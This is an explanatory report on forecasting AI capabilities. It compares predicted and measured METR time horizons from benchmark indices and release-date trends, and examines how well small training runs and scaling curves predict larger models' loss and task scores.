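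Shortly afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including another high one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting the index lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro, on which Anthropic had published no score. Opus 4.6 dropped from far above Codex to slightly below it, though nobody had retested either model. In METR's measurements, Opus 4.6 has about twice the time horizon of Codex.

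### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and at least two people forecast its time horizons before METR reported any. Donahue's forecast, dated the same day, was 16 hours at 50% success and 2.7 hours at 80%, based on a straight line fitted to 14 models (R² = 0.977). Donahue also fitted curves and used other groups of models. Six such fits, with R² values between 0.946 and 0.977, gave 80% horizons ranging from 0.9 to 4.3 hours. All six matched past models closely, but their predictions for Mythos Preview, whose score was 10 points above any in the data, differed by a factor of almost five.

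*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has advised METR and Epoch AI, fits the logarithm of the time horizon to scores on the AECI, Anthropic's published version of the index. The AECI uses the same method but adds internal benchmarks. The consultant read the scores off a chart. The R² for the 50% horizon was above 0.99. The fitted line gave horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% and 5.5 hours at 80% for Mythos Preview, and 18.8 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7.

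The consultant warned in advance that METR's tasks were too short to confirm a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and said the 80% horizon would be the fair test. In May, METR could say only that the 50% horizon was above 16 hours, but it estimated the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The consultant's forecast for the 80% horizon was too high by a factor of 1.8.

In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant replies that METR tested an early version from February or March, whereas the AECI score was for the version launched in April. The UK's AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between the two versions on some of its cybersecurity tests, and the consultant thinks a similar gap in software engineering is plausible. To explain the consultant's whole error, the launch version would need an 80% horizon 1.8 times as long as the early version's. If it did, Donahue's forecast,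 which also relied on scores published at the launch, would be too low by a factor of two. Only a METR test of the launch version could settle this. Naam gives a figure of about 4 hours for the model in November 2026, which would make the consultant's forecast too high by a factor of 1.4.

The estimates also moved when Anthropic changed its benchmarks. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, and all the earlier scores on its chart shifted slightly. The consultant, who took this to mean that Anthropic had recalculated them on the smaller set, refitted the line. The 50% estimate fell from 18.8 to 15.4 hours for Opus 4.7 and from 40.3 to 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview, whose 80% estimate fell from 5.5 to 4.6 hours. For Opus 4.8, the new line gave a 50% estimate of 20.0 hours and an 80% estimate of 2.8 hours.

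Changing the benchmarks cut estimates for unchanged models by about 15 to 20%. The ratio between the two models' 50% estimates rose only from 2.1 to 2.2, so most of the shift affected both models. The revised estimate of 4.6 hours is closer to METR's 3.1, but the consultant made it after seeing METR's result, so it doesn't count as a forecast.

The table compares the predictions with METR's corrected values. Mythos Preview's are from the early version.

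| Forecast | Model and level | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 50% | 4.9 h | 3.7 h | 1.3× too high |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | GPT-5.2, 50% | 3.5 h | 5.9 h | 1.7× too low |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | 2.6 h | 4.9 h | 1.9× too low |
| Followers' average, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 7.9 h | 12.0 h | 1.5× too low |
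| Followers' average, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | 8.7 h | 5.8 h | 1.5× too high |
| Forecaster's judgement, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 8.7 h | 12.0 h | 1.4× too low |
| Forecaster's judgement, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | 8.25 h | 5.8 h | 1.4× too high |
| Donahue, April 2026 | Mythos Preview, 50% | 16 h | above 16 h | not measurable |
| Donahue, April 2026 | Mythos Preview, 80% | 2.7 h | 3.1 h | 1.1× too low |
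| AECI, 25 benchmarks | Mythos Preview, 50% | 40.3 h | above 16 h | not measurable |
| AECI, 25 benchmarks | Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 h | 3.1 h | 1.8× too high |
| AECI, 11 benchmarks (after the result) | Mythos Preview, 80% | 4.6 h | 3.1 h | 1.5× too high |

A prediction error of a factor of 1.5 is about 0.6 doublings, or about two months of progress at METR's doubling time of 89 days. Predictions with that error can distinguish a model with a two-hour time horizon from one with a ten-hour horizon, but are too coarse to rank the leading models released in the same season.

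Some of the error comes from METR's measurements. All the forecasts of the 50% horizon in the table that METR could check lie within its published intervals, except the Opus 4.5 forecast, which is a few minutes below the lower end. The 80% horizon is no more stable as a forecasting target. METR first gave Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and its corrected value on the newer suite is 49 minutes. The two values differ by a factor of 1.8, which is as large as the AECI's error on Mythos Preview.

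### Scores that developers choose to publish

Developers choose which benchmark results to announce with a new model, and their choice affects any index built from those announcements. Suppose a developer has eight results, each of which would estimate the model's capability with an independent error of 4 points. The average of all eight has an error of about 1.4 points. If the developer publishes only the four most favourable results, their average will be too high by an expected 2.9 points, even if each result is reported accurately. At 5 points per doubling, the predicted horizon is then about 1.5 times as long as it should be.

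Inflated individual scores seem to be a smaller problem. Donahue cites earlier research on 180 pairs of results, in which developers' own scores were on average 1.13 percentage points higher than independent ones. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, that difference raises a model's apparent capability by only 0.2 ECI points when it scores around 50%, and by about 1.1 points when it scores 95%.

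Selection biases the forecast only if it differs between the new model's scores and the old ones. It did in February 2026, when older models had results from independent testers and the two new ones had only their developers' results. Donahue found that scores based on the two sources differed by roughly 6 to 11 points. A doubling on Donahue's scale takes about 11 points, so mixing the sources could shift a forecast by between half a doubling and a full one. Donahue therefore used developers' results for every model except one.

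Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick favourable results. To limit the effect, it runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favourable. These results take time to arrive, so a forecast made in a model's first week, when forecasting saves the most waiting, depends most heavily on the results the developer chose to publish.

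### Benchmarks that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks using *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI takes this agreement as a reason to summarise capability in one number.

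Each pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more stable, but any single correlation could be far off.

A larger problem is that the models come from different years. Suppose two benchmarks measure entirely unrelated skills, and both skills improve by 15 points a year across the industry. Around that trend, each model's two scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 points. For models released evenly over a period, the expected correlation is

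variance due to release date / (variance due to release date + 16)

Two capability scores have a correlation of 0.91 across models released over three years, entirely because of their shared trend. Over that period, the trend alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 13 points (a variance of 169). Among models released in the same three months, the trend contributes a variance of only 1.2, and the correlation is 0.07.

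Epoch AI notes that its own correlations depend partly on the range of models each benchmark covers. METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark. A benchmark that covers only a single year of releases is less likely to show a high correlation. In a shorter version of the analysis, Epoch AI says this helps to explain some of the high correlations for METR's horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models do differ.

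To remove the effect of release date from both measures, the forecaster regresses the log horizon on release date and keeps the residuals, which show how far each model's log horizon is above or below the level expected for its date. The forecaster then does the same for the capability score and correlates the two sets of residuals. The square of this *partial correlation* is the share of the remaining variation in log horizon that the score can explain.

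Donahue's table of scores, horizons and release dates makes the calculation possible for METR's models.

| Models | R² from release date alone | R² from score alone | Share of what date leaves that the score explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19, March 2023 to February 2026 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 18% |
| The 14 reasoning-era models | 0.94 | 0.98 | 63% |

Release date alone predicts nearly as well as the capability score in both groups. It could give an R² of 0.93 without any benchmark data, so an R² of 0.92 or 0.95 for an index is weak evidence that the index adds predictive information.

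Among the 14 newer models, using the score along with release date reduces the typical error in predicting time horizon from 0.40 doublings to 0.25, or from about 32% to 19%. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out two days apart in August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 11 points higher and had twice the horizon. Including the five older models weakens the result, largely because GPT-4 scores 27 points below Claude 3 Opus even though METR gives both a horizon of 4 minutes. For all 19 models, a 95% interval for the partial correlation between score and horizon, controlling for release date, runs from about zero to 0.75.

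These figures make the index look more accurate than it would be in a real forecast. They describe the models used in the fitting, and Donahue's scores date from spring 2026, when the difficulty of each benchmark was much better known than when the models came out. The December 2025 forecasts used the scores available at the time to distinguish three models from the same month, and they missed by 0.7 doublings on average.

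The test also requires the index and the horizon to come from separate data. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, its staff wrote in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that METR's benchmarks were not inputs but might be added. Epoch's later correlation analysis includes METR's horizons and describes the benchmarks it compares as inputs to the index. That wording may be loose, since inputs must be scores between 0 and 1 and time horizons are not. If METR's results do now enter the ECI in some form, a model's index score is partly based on the horizon it is supposed to predict, and a forecaster should remove those results from the index before testing the line.

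### Could both measures share a distortion?

Controlling for release date does not correct for a flaw shared by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons. The dispute is about 2024, when both measures began to rise faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, and treats the two as consistent. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

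The objection is that METR's scale and the ECI both combine older, simpler tests with newer ones that require many steps of reasoning. METR's shortest tasks are single software actions, and its longer ones chain many such actions. The ECI relies on older knowledge tests for weak models and on newer mathematics and coding tests for strong ones. If reasoning had always improved twice as fast as knowledge, a scale that measured mostly knowledge until 2024 and mostly reasoning afterwards would show progress doubling in speed that year, even though neither skill had accelerated. If both scales made that switch at about the same time, they would both show the same false acceleration.

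Some evidence suggests that the apparent acceleration in capability scores may come from the switch to new tests. The ECI benchmarks released since 2024 separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as the earlier ones. METR's results start rising faster near the point where models have mastered the single actions and started on the longer tasks. WeirdML, a single benchmark that covers the whole period, shows no acceleration. This evidence is not conclusive, because reasoning models arrived at the same time as the new tests, and a real acceleration would look much the same.

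Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cross-checked four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them. It also notes that few benchmarks span enough years to detect acceleration, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The measures come mostly from programming and mathematics, where reasoning models are strongest, so their agreement could reflect a shared distortion.

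A distortion shared by both measures does not spoil forecasts of METR's next published number as long as both keep the same mix of tests. METR's November 2026 update changed one of those measures, so a line fitted to the older horizons needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it.

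## How well do small training runs predict what a larger model can do?

AI developers forecast a large model's performance by training much smaller ones first and extending the trend. The small models' results are the indicator, the large model's performance is the outcome, and the lead time is the weeks or months the large run takes. These forecasts work well for the average error a model makes when predicting text. They are less reliable for choosing between training datasets, and often poor for scores on a particular task.

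### From compute to loss to task score

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations in training. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The usual curve is a power law:

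L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here C is compute, b is negative, and c is the *irreducible loss*, which no amount of compute removes.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.300, 2.971 and 2.710. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.329 and the second by 0.261, or 79% as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 79% as much as the one before, a run with a million units should reach a loss of about 2.10. The fitted curve is loss = aC^b + c, where C is compute, a = 1.6, b = −0.1 and c = 1.7.

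A second curve converts loss into a task score. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use an S-shaped one, which we can write as

score = g + h / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

where g is the score from guessing, g + h is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k is the steepness. On a four-choice test with g = 0.25, h = 0.75, k = 6 and L₀ = 2.3, the three small models would score 25%, 26% and 31%, and the large one 83%.

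Small errors grow along this chain. If noise had raised the middle loss by 0.01, the forecast would be a loss of 1.98 and a score of 90%. If noise had lowered it by 0.01, the forecast would be a loss of 2.21 and a score of 72%. Both forecasts also assume that the forecaster already knows the S-curve, but they could hardly tell from three scores between 25% and 31% where it turns upward.

### The GPT-4 predictions

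The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fit to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The actual loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in a benchmark called HumanEval, using models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. The formula was

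−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

OpenAI wrote that other abilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking after being told how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

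The successes are impressive, but they concern one model and quantities that suit the method. OpenAI chose to predict loss because loss is less noisy than other measures, and restricted the coding forecast to problems that every small model solved at least once. It also gave no prediction interval, so we can't tell how large an error it would have considered normal.

### How far a loss curve extends

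Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the quality of a loss forecast depends mainly on how thoroughly researchers tune the small models. They fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, no curve was visible. With 64 combinations the curve was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

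Small models need careful tuning because fewer settings suit them. Only 7.9% of random combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore tends to raise the losses of the smallest models most, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the large model too optimistic. More runs with the same bad settings would not reveal the problem.

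Even well-tuned curves become unreliable far from the data. Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves to independent samples of 128 runs each. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. In the example above, an error of 0.01 in the middle loss changes the forecast by about 0.02 for a run ten times larger than the largest small run, but by about 0.12 for a run 10,000 times larger. It also moves the estimate of c from 1.7 to 1.2 or 2.0, depending on the direction of the error.

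The assumption about irreducible loss can reverse a decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of normalization layers, which keep the signals inside a network at a steady scale. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the extrapolated curves showed the older design eventually overtaking the newer one, at sizes beyond any they had tested. When both designs shared one irreducible loss, the newer design stayed ahead. They preferred the newer design, partly because it did better near the tested sizes, where the curves are most reliable.

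### Choosing training data

Developers often need only to know which of two datasets will produce the better large model. To test whether small models can predict this, Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. A *seed* fixes the random starting values and the order of the data. The researchers calculated *decision accuracy*, the share of the 300 possible pairs of datasets in which the dataset that gave the better small model also gave the better billion-parameter model; random guessing would score 50%.

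Ranking the datasets by the average score of models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, for roughly 2% of the large model's compute. Eight methods of fitting curves across several sizes did no better for the same compute. This is surprising because a fitted curve, unlike a ranking at one size, could predict that one dataset will overtake another. Extrapolation probably adds errors of its own that cancel this advantage.

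Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Models trained with about 1/100,000 of the target model's compute could rank datasets on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, models much smaller than the target did not beat chance by a useful margin.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, explain much of this variation with two quantities:

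signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / mean score

The signal is the difference in scores between models trained on different datasets with similar compute. The noise is how much a single model's scores vary between *checkpoints*, copies of the model that developers save during training. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, scores on the harder ARC Challenge spanned 1.7 percentage points, even though the model was barely changing.

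If two datasets truly differ by 1 point and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the small models will rank them correctly 76% of the time. If the true difference is 2 points, this rises to 92%. Like the reliability ratio, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore depends on how much the datasets being compared differ, as well as on the test.

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy (R² = 0.626), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. Noise in a 13-billion-parameter model's results explained 43% of the variation in the error when forecasting its score. This noise limits any forecast, since even a perfect curve cannot predict which checkpoint will score well by chance.

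A shorter test can be better if it is less noisy. When Heineman and colleagues kept only the 16 of the MMLU benchmark's 57 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios, decision accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points. A later paper, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), supports the general pattern. It compared batch sizes (the amount of text a model processes before each update) for models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Task scores varied much more than loss, but where the scores formed a clear curve, they gave nearly the same best batch size as loss did.

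### Why task scores are harder to forecast

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Only 18 (39%) improved along a smooth, predictable curve. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to fit.

A task's category can change with the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in that earlier study but followed a clean curve in the DataDecide models. BoolQ scores appeared to have no trend in DataDecide because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of experiments under the methods of the time, and Lourie, Hu and Cho accept that better techniques might raise it.

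Sudden jumps can occur even when the loss falls smoothly. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) starts from the fact that a model must usually get every token of an answer right. The pass rate is then the product of the tokens' probabilities, or e^(−n × l) for an answer of n tokens with an average loss of l. For a 100-token answer, halving the loss three times has this effect:

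| Loss per token | Pass rate | −ln(pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.7% | 5 |
| 0.025 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.0125 | 29% | 1.25 |

With 100 attempts per problem, the weakest model would almost certainly never succeed, and its pass rate would be impossible to estimate. OpenAI therefore needed problems that small models sometimes solve. It forecast the logarithm of the pass rate because the last column is smooth.

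Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to the wrong options. Forecasting a score requires forecasting those probabilities as well as the right answer's. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but also raises that of the most likely wrong option from 8% to 22%. Its score on that question falls from 1 to 0, even though it has improved at predicting the right answer.

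Chance during training also affects results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer sums. At many sizes, models that differed only in their random seed split into two groups, one that did well and one that did poorly. If a researcher trains only one model per size, the same ability can therefore appear to improve gradually or suddenly, depending on the seeds used. A forecast for such a task should give the probability that a model will land in the group that does well.

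When the training data changes, loss may no longer predict scores. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large improvement on one kind may barely change it. If code makes up 5% of the test text, a drop of 0.2 in the loss on code lowers the average by only 0.01. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that which of two training datasets seemed better for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, depended on the text used to measure loss.

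Loss predicts task scores much better when the data stay fixed. In the 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues, models with either of the two layer designs scored similarly on several tasks whenever they had the same loss. Researchers can therefore use loss to settle many questions about a model's design, but Lourie and colleagues warn that they cannot use it to settle questions about data.

### Do smoother measures restore predictability?

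People often reply that performance on the tasks is predictable and the scoring is at fault. Heineman and colleagues tested this by replacing success rates with *bits per byte*, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The table shows the decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, and the relative error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's performance from models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

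| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 68% | 95% | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74% | 95% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 60% | 62% | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| Jeopardy (general knowledge) | 82% | 83% | 3.5% | 18.6% |

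Bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and reduced the forecast error on 73%. But this smoother measure replaces the outcome as well as the indicator, so a forecaster who predicts a large model's bits per byte on GSM8K still doesn't know how many problems the model will solve.

Magnusson and colleagues ran the stricter test, scoring the small models by the probability of the right answer but still scoring the large one by accuracy. Decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks. On two mathematics benchmarks it stayed near chance, and exceeded 80% only when they changed the large model's outcome measure too. So smoother scoring helps predict real success on some tasks, but on fewer than its success with bits per byte suggests.

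Another approach is to test how well a model predicts the steps of a solution, since a small model that cannot solve a problem may still predict parts of its solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's written solution and check, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most probable. On the DataDecide models, this measure reached a decision accuracy above 85% with about 1/100,000 of the target compute, whereas comparing success rates needed more than a tenth of it. However, the measure was the best of 80 candidates, so part of its lead may be luck.

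Patel and colleagues also forecast the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model from the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps. Forecasts based on the new measure had an average error of 2.4 percentage points over ten tasks, compared with 5.9 for those based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early checkpoints with an R² above 0.9, but the loss curve's forecast was off by 9 points and the new measure's by 0.3.

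The new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten tasks, and on OpenBookQA, a science test, it missed by 6.9 points while the compute curve was almost exact. The experiment followed one model through further training, so it doesn't show that the curves hold from a small model to a larger one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also avoids averaging the loss. Its neural network uses the losses on individual tokens together with early task scores. Across 66 tasks, its accuracy forecasts were on average 44% better than those from S-shaped curves based on average loss.

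### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The forecasts so far mostly concern *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then often use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful answers and can change its abilities without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Patel and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models from different families after this further training. The models' loss on ordinary web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their scores on six difficult benchmarks. A combination of measures based on expert solutions reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that were not used to choose it.

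Reinforcement learning is also harder to forecast from its own early results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and tested forecasts made from the first 20% of each. They used a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value)

The best curve-fitting method had a skill of 0.62 on loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), meaning its typical error was 38% of the error from assuming no change. On reinforcement-learning runs, the best curve-fitting method had a skill of only 0.13, barely better than assuming no change.

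Language models that also read the run's settings, description and code did better, with a skill of up to 0.43 on reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues attribute about a third of the best model's advantage over curve fitting to the description and code. But no method could reliably predict which runs would eventually fail.

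## How well does a past trend predict later models and their use in real work?

The simplest indicator of a model's ability is its release date, which anyone can look up without testing the model. A forecaster who combined release dates with METR's seven-month doubling time in early 2025 would have predicted about half the time horizon measured six months later and about a seventh of the one measured after eighteen months, because progress sped up. The trend is also a poor predictor of how much research AI agents finish inside AI companies, because that work is messier than METR's tasks and the companies measure task length and success differently.

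### The seven-month doubling and what followed

Semafor's *Large language models improving exponentially, report finds* (2025) reported that if METR's original trend continued, with horizons doubling every seven months, AI could take on months-long projects by the early 2030s. Even then, one of the researchers warned against naive extrapolation.

Horizons grew much faster. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, they double about every 3.6 months in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. If a model has a horizon of h₀ today and horizons double every D months, the forecast for L months later is

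h₀ × 2^(L / D)

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which has a horizon of about one hour.

| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 h | 3.2 h | 3.4 h (GPT-5) |
| 12 months | 3.3 h | 10 h | 12 h (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| 18 months | 5.9 h | 32 h | about 40 h (GPT-6 Astra) |
| 24 months | 11 h | 102 h | |
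| 36 months | 35 h | 1,024 h | |

The ratio between the two forecasts doubles with every 7.4 months of lead time. An error in the starting value changes forecasts by the same factor at every lead time. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were 90 minutes, every forecast in the table would be too low by a factor of 1.5. The choice of doubling time therefore makes little difference to a forecast two weeks ahead, but three years ahead it matters much more than a starting error of that size.

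The 3.6-month rate became known only after METR had tested these models, so that column is not a successful forecast. The value for GPT-6 Astra is rough because it comes from a press account and a newer set of tasks.

A month of work (167 hours) is 7.4 doublings from one hour. The slow trend reaches it in mid-2029 and the fast one in spring 2027.

### Six models or six years

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report already noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported this.

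Six points are too few to estimate a growth rate precisely. Suppose six models come out at even intervals over a year, and their horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling. If the best-fitting doubling time is four months, its 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 8.9 months, which includes seven months. A forecaster in early 2025 had one precise estimate that might be out of date and a current one that was nearly useless on its own. Reporting forecasts at both rates would have been more honest than picking one.

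A doubling time can also change when the tasks change. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two fits mostly covered the same models. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The original GPT-4 came out 29 months before GPT-5. Based on the old suite's estimates, horizons doubled every 6.2 months between those releases, compared with every 4.9 months on the new suite.

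METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different trend. The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, but most of the old tasks were still in the suite, so a result just inside it is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

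In April 2026, Lee wrote that the most recent acceleration might be a statistical artifact because the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was so uncertain. The November results, which include longer tasks, make that less likely. They are also evidence against a prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

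### A forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026 and revised it within weeks. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* sets out the reasoning. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours. Extending it to December gives very different results depending on which years determine the growth rate:

| Years used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
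|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 h |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 h |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 h |

Cotra's median forecast for the December time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. She based it mainly on a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles twice a year. A few weeks into the year, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once in six attempts and four every time. Cotra raised the December forecast to more than 100 hours and concluded that the previous year's trend alone would have been a better guide than the trend over the previous seven years.

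By late November, the reported horizon was around 40 hours, well above the January median. The extrapolations from recent years were closest, and the revised forecast looked too high with a month left.

The revision may have given too much weight to one result. Doubling 12 hours every 3.5 months from early February gives about 100 hours in December. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, and record-high measurements usually include some luck. The 2025 trend alone would have put the model at about 9 hours, which grows to about 75 hours by December at the same rate. A forecaster could reasonably start between 9 and 12 hours, for the same reasons that regression calibration moves a noisy score towards the trend.

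### Four curves through the same data

A constant doubling time assumes exponential growth, and METR's data cannot confirm that assumption. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the January 2026 data with item response theory, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and a model's ability depends on its release date in one of four ways:

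- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon
- a quadratic curve, which means growth faster than exponential
- a power law, which can bend up or down
- an S-curve with a ceiling.

All four curves fit about equally well. In the reanalysis, their scores for predicting individual results left out of the fit differ by at most about 6 points. However, the curves diverge after the last known result. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years under each curve. Some forecasts of fully automated coding use the 125-year threshold.

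| Shape | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

For the 125-year threshold, switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves the date by 31 months, more than the full 28-month width of the straight line's 95% interval. The S-curve gives no date at all. Each interval covers only the random error under one curve shape, so a forecaster who publishes just one interval greatly understates the uncertainty.

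A bend too small to detect in past data can have this effect. Suppose 14 models come out at even intervals over 30 months, and their horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling. Suppose also that the true trend bends upward by 0.002 × t² doublings, where t is the number of months from the middle of the period. Over the 30 months, the curve stays within 0.3 doublings of the best straight line. The estimate of the 0.002 coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.0017, so the data could not show whether the bend exists.

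Two years after the last model, however, the curve is 2.9 doublings above the line, or a factor of about seven. The usual 95% prediction interval around the line is only ±1.7 doublings at that point, because its formula assumes that the trend is straight. More models from the same 30 months would narrow the interval without making that assumption more reliable.

In response to the reanalysis, a METR staff member said that METR has data back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. Adding the older results did not distinguish between the four shapes, but it revealed a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no smooth curve fits well. The reanalysis also treats the human task times as exact, so its intervals would be too narrow even if the shape were known.

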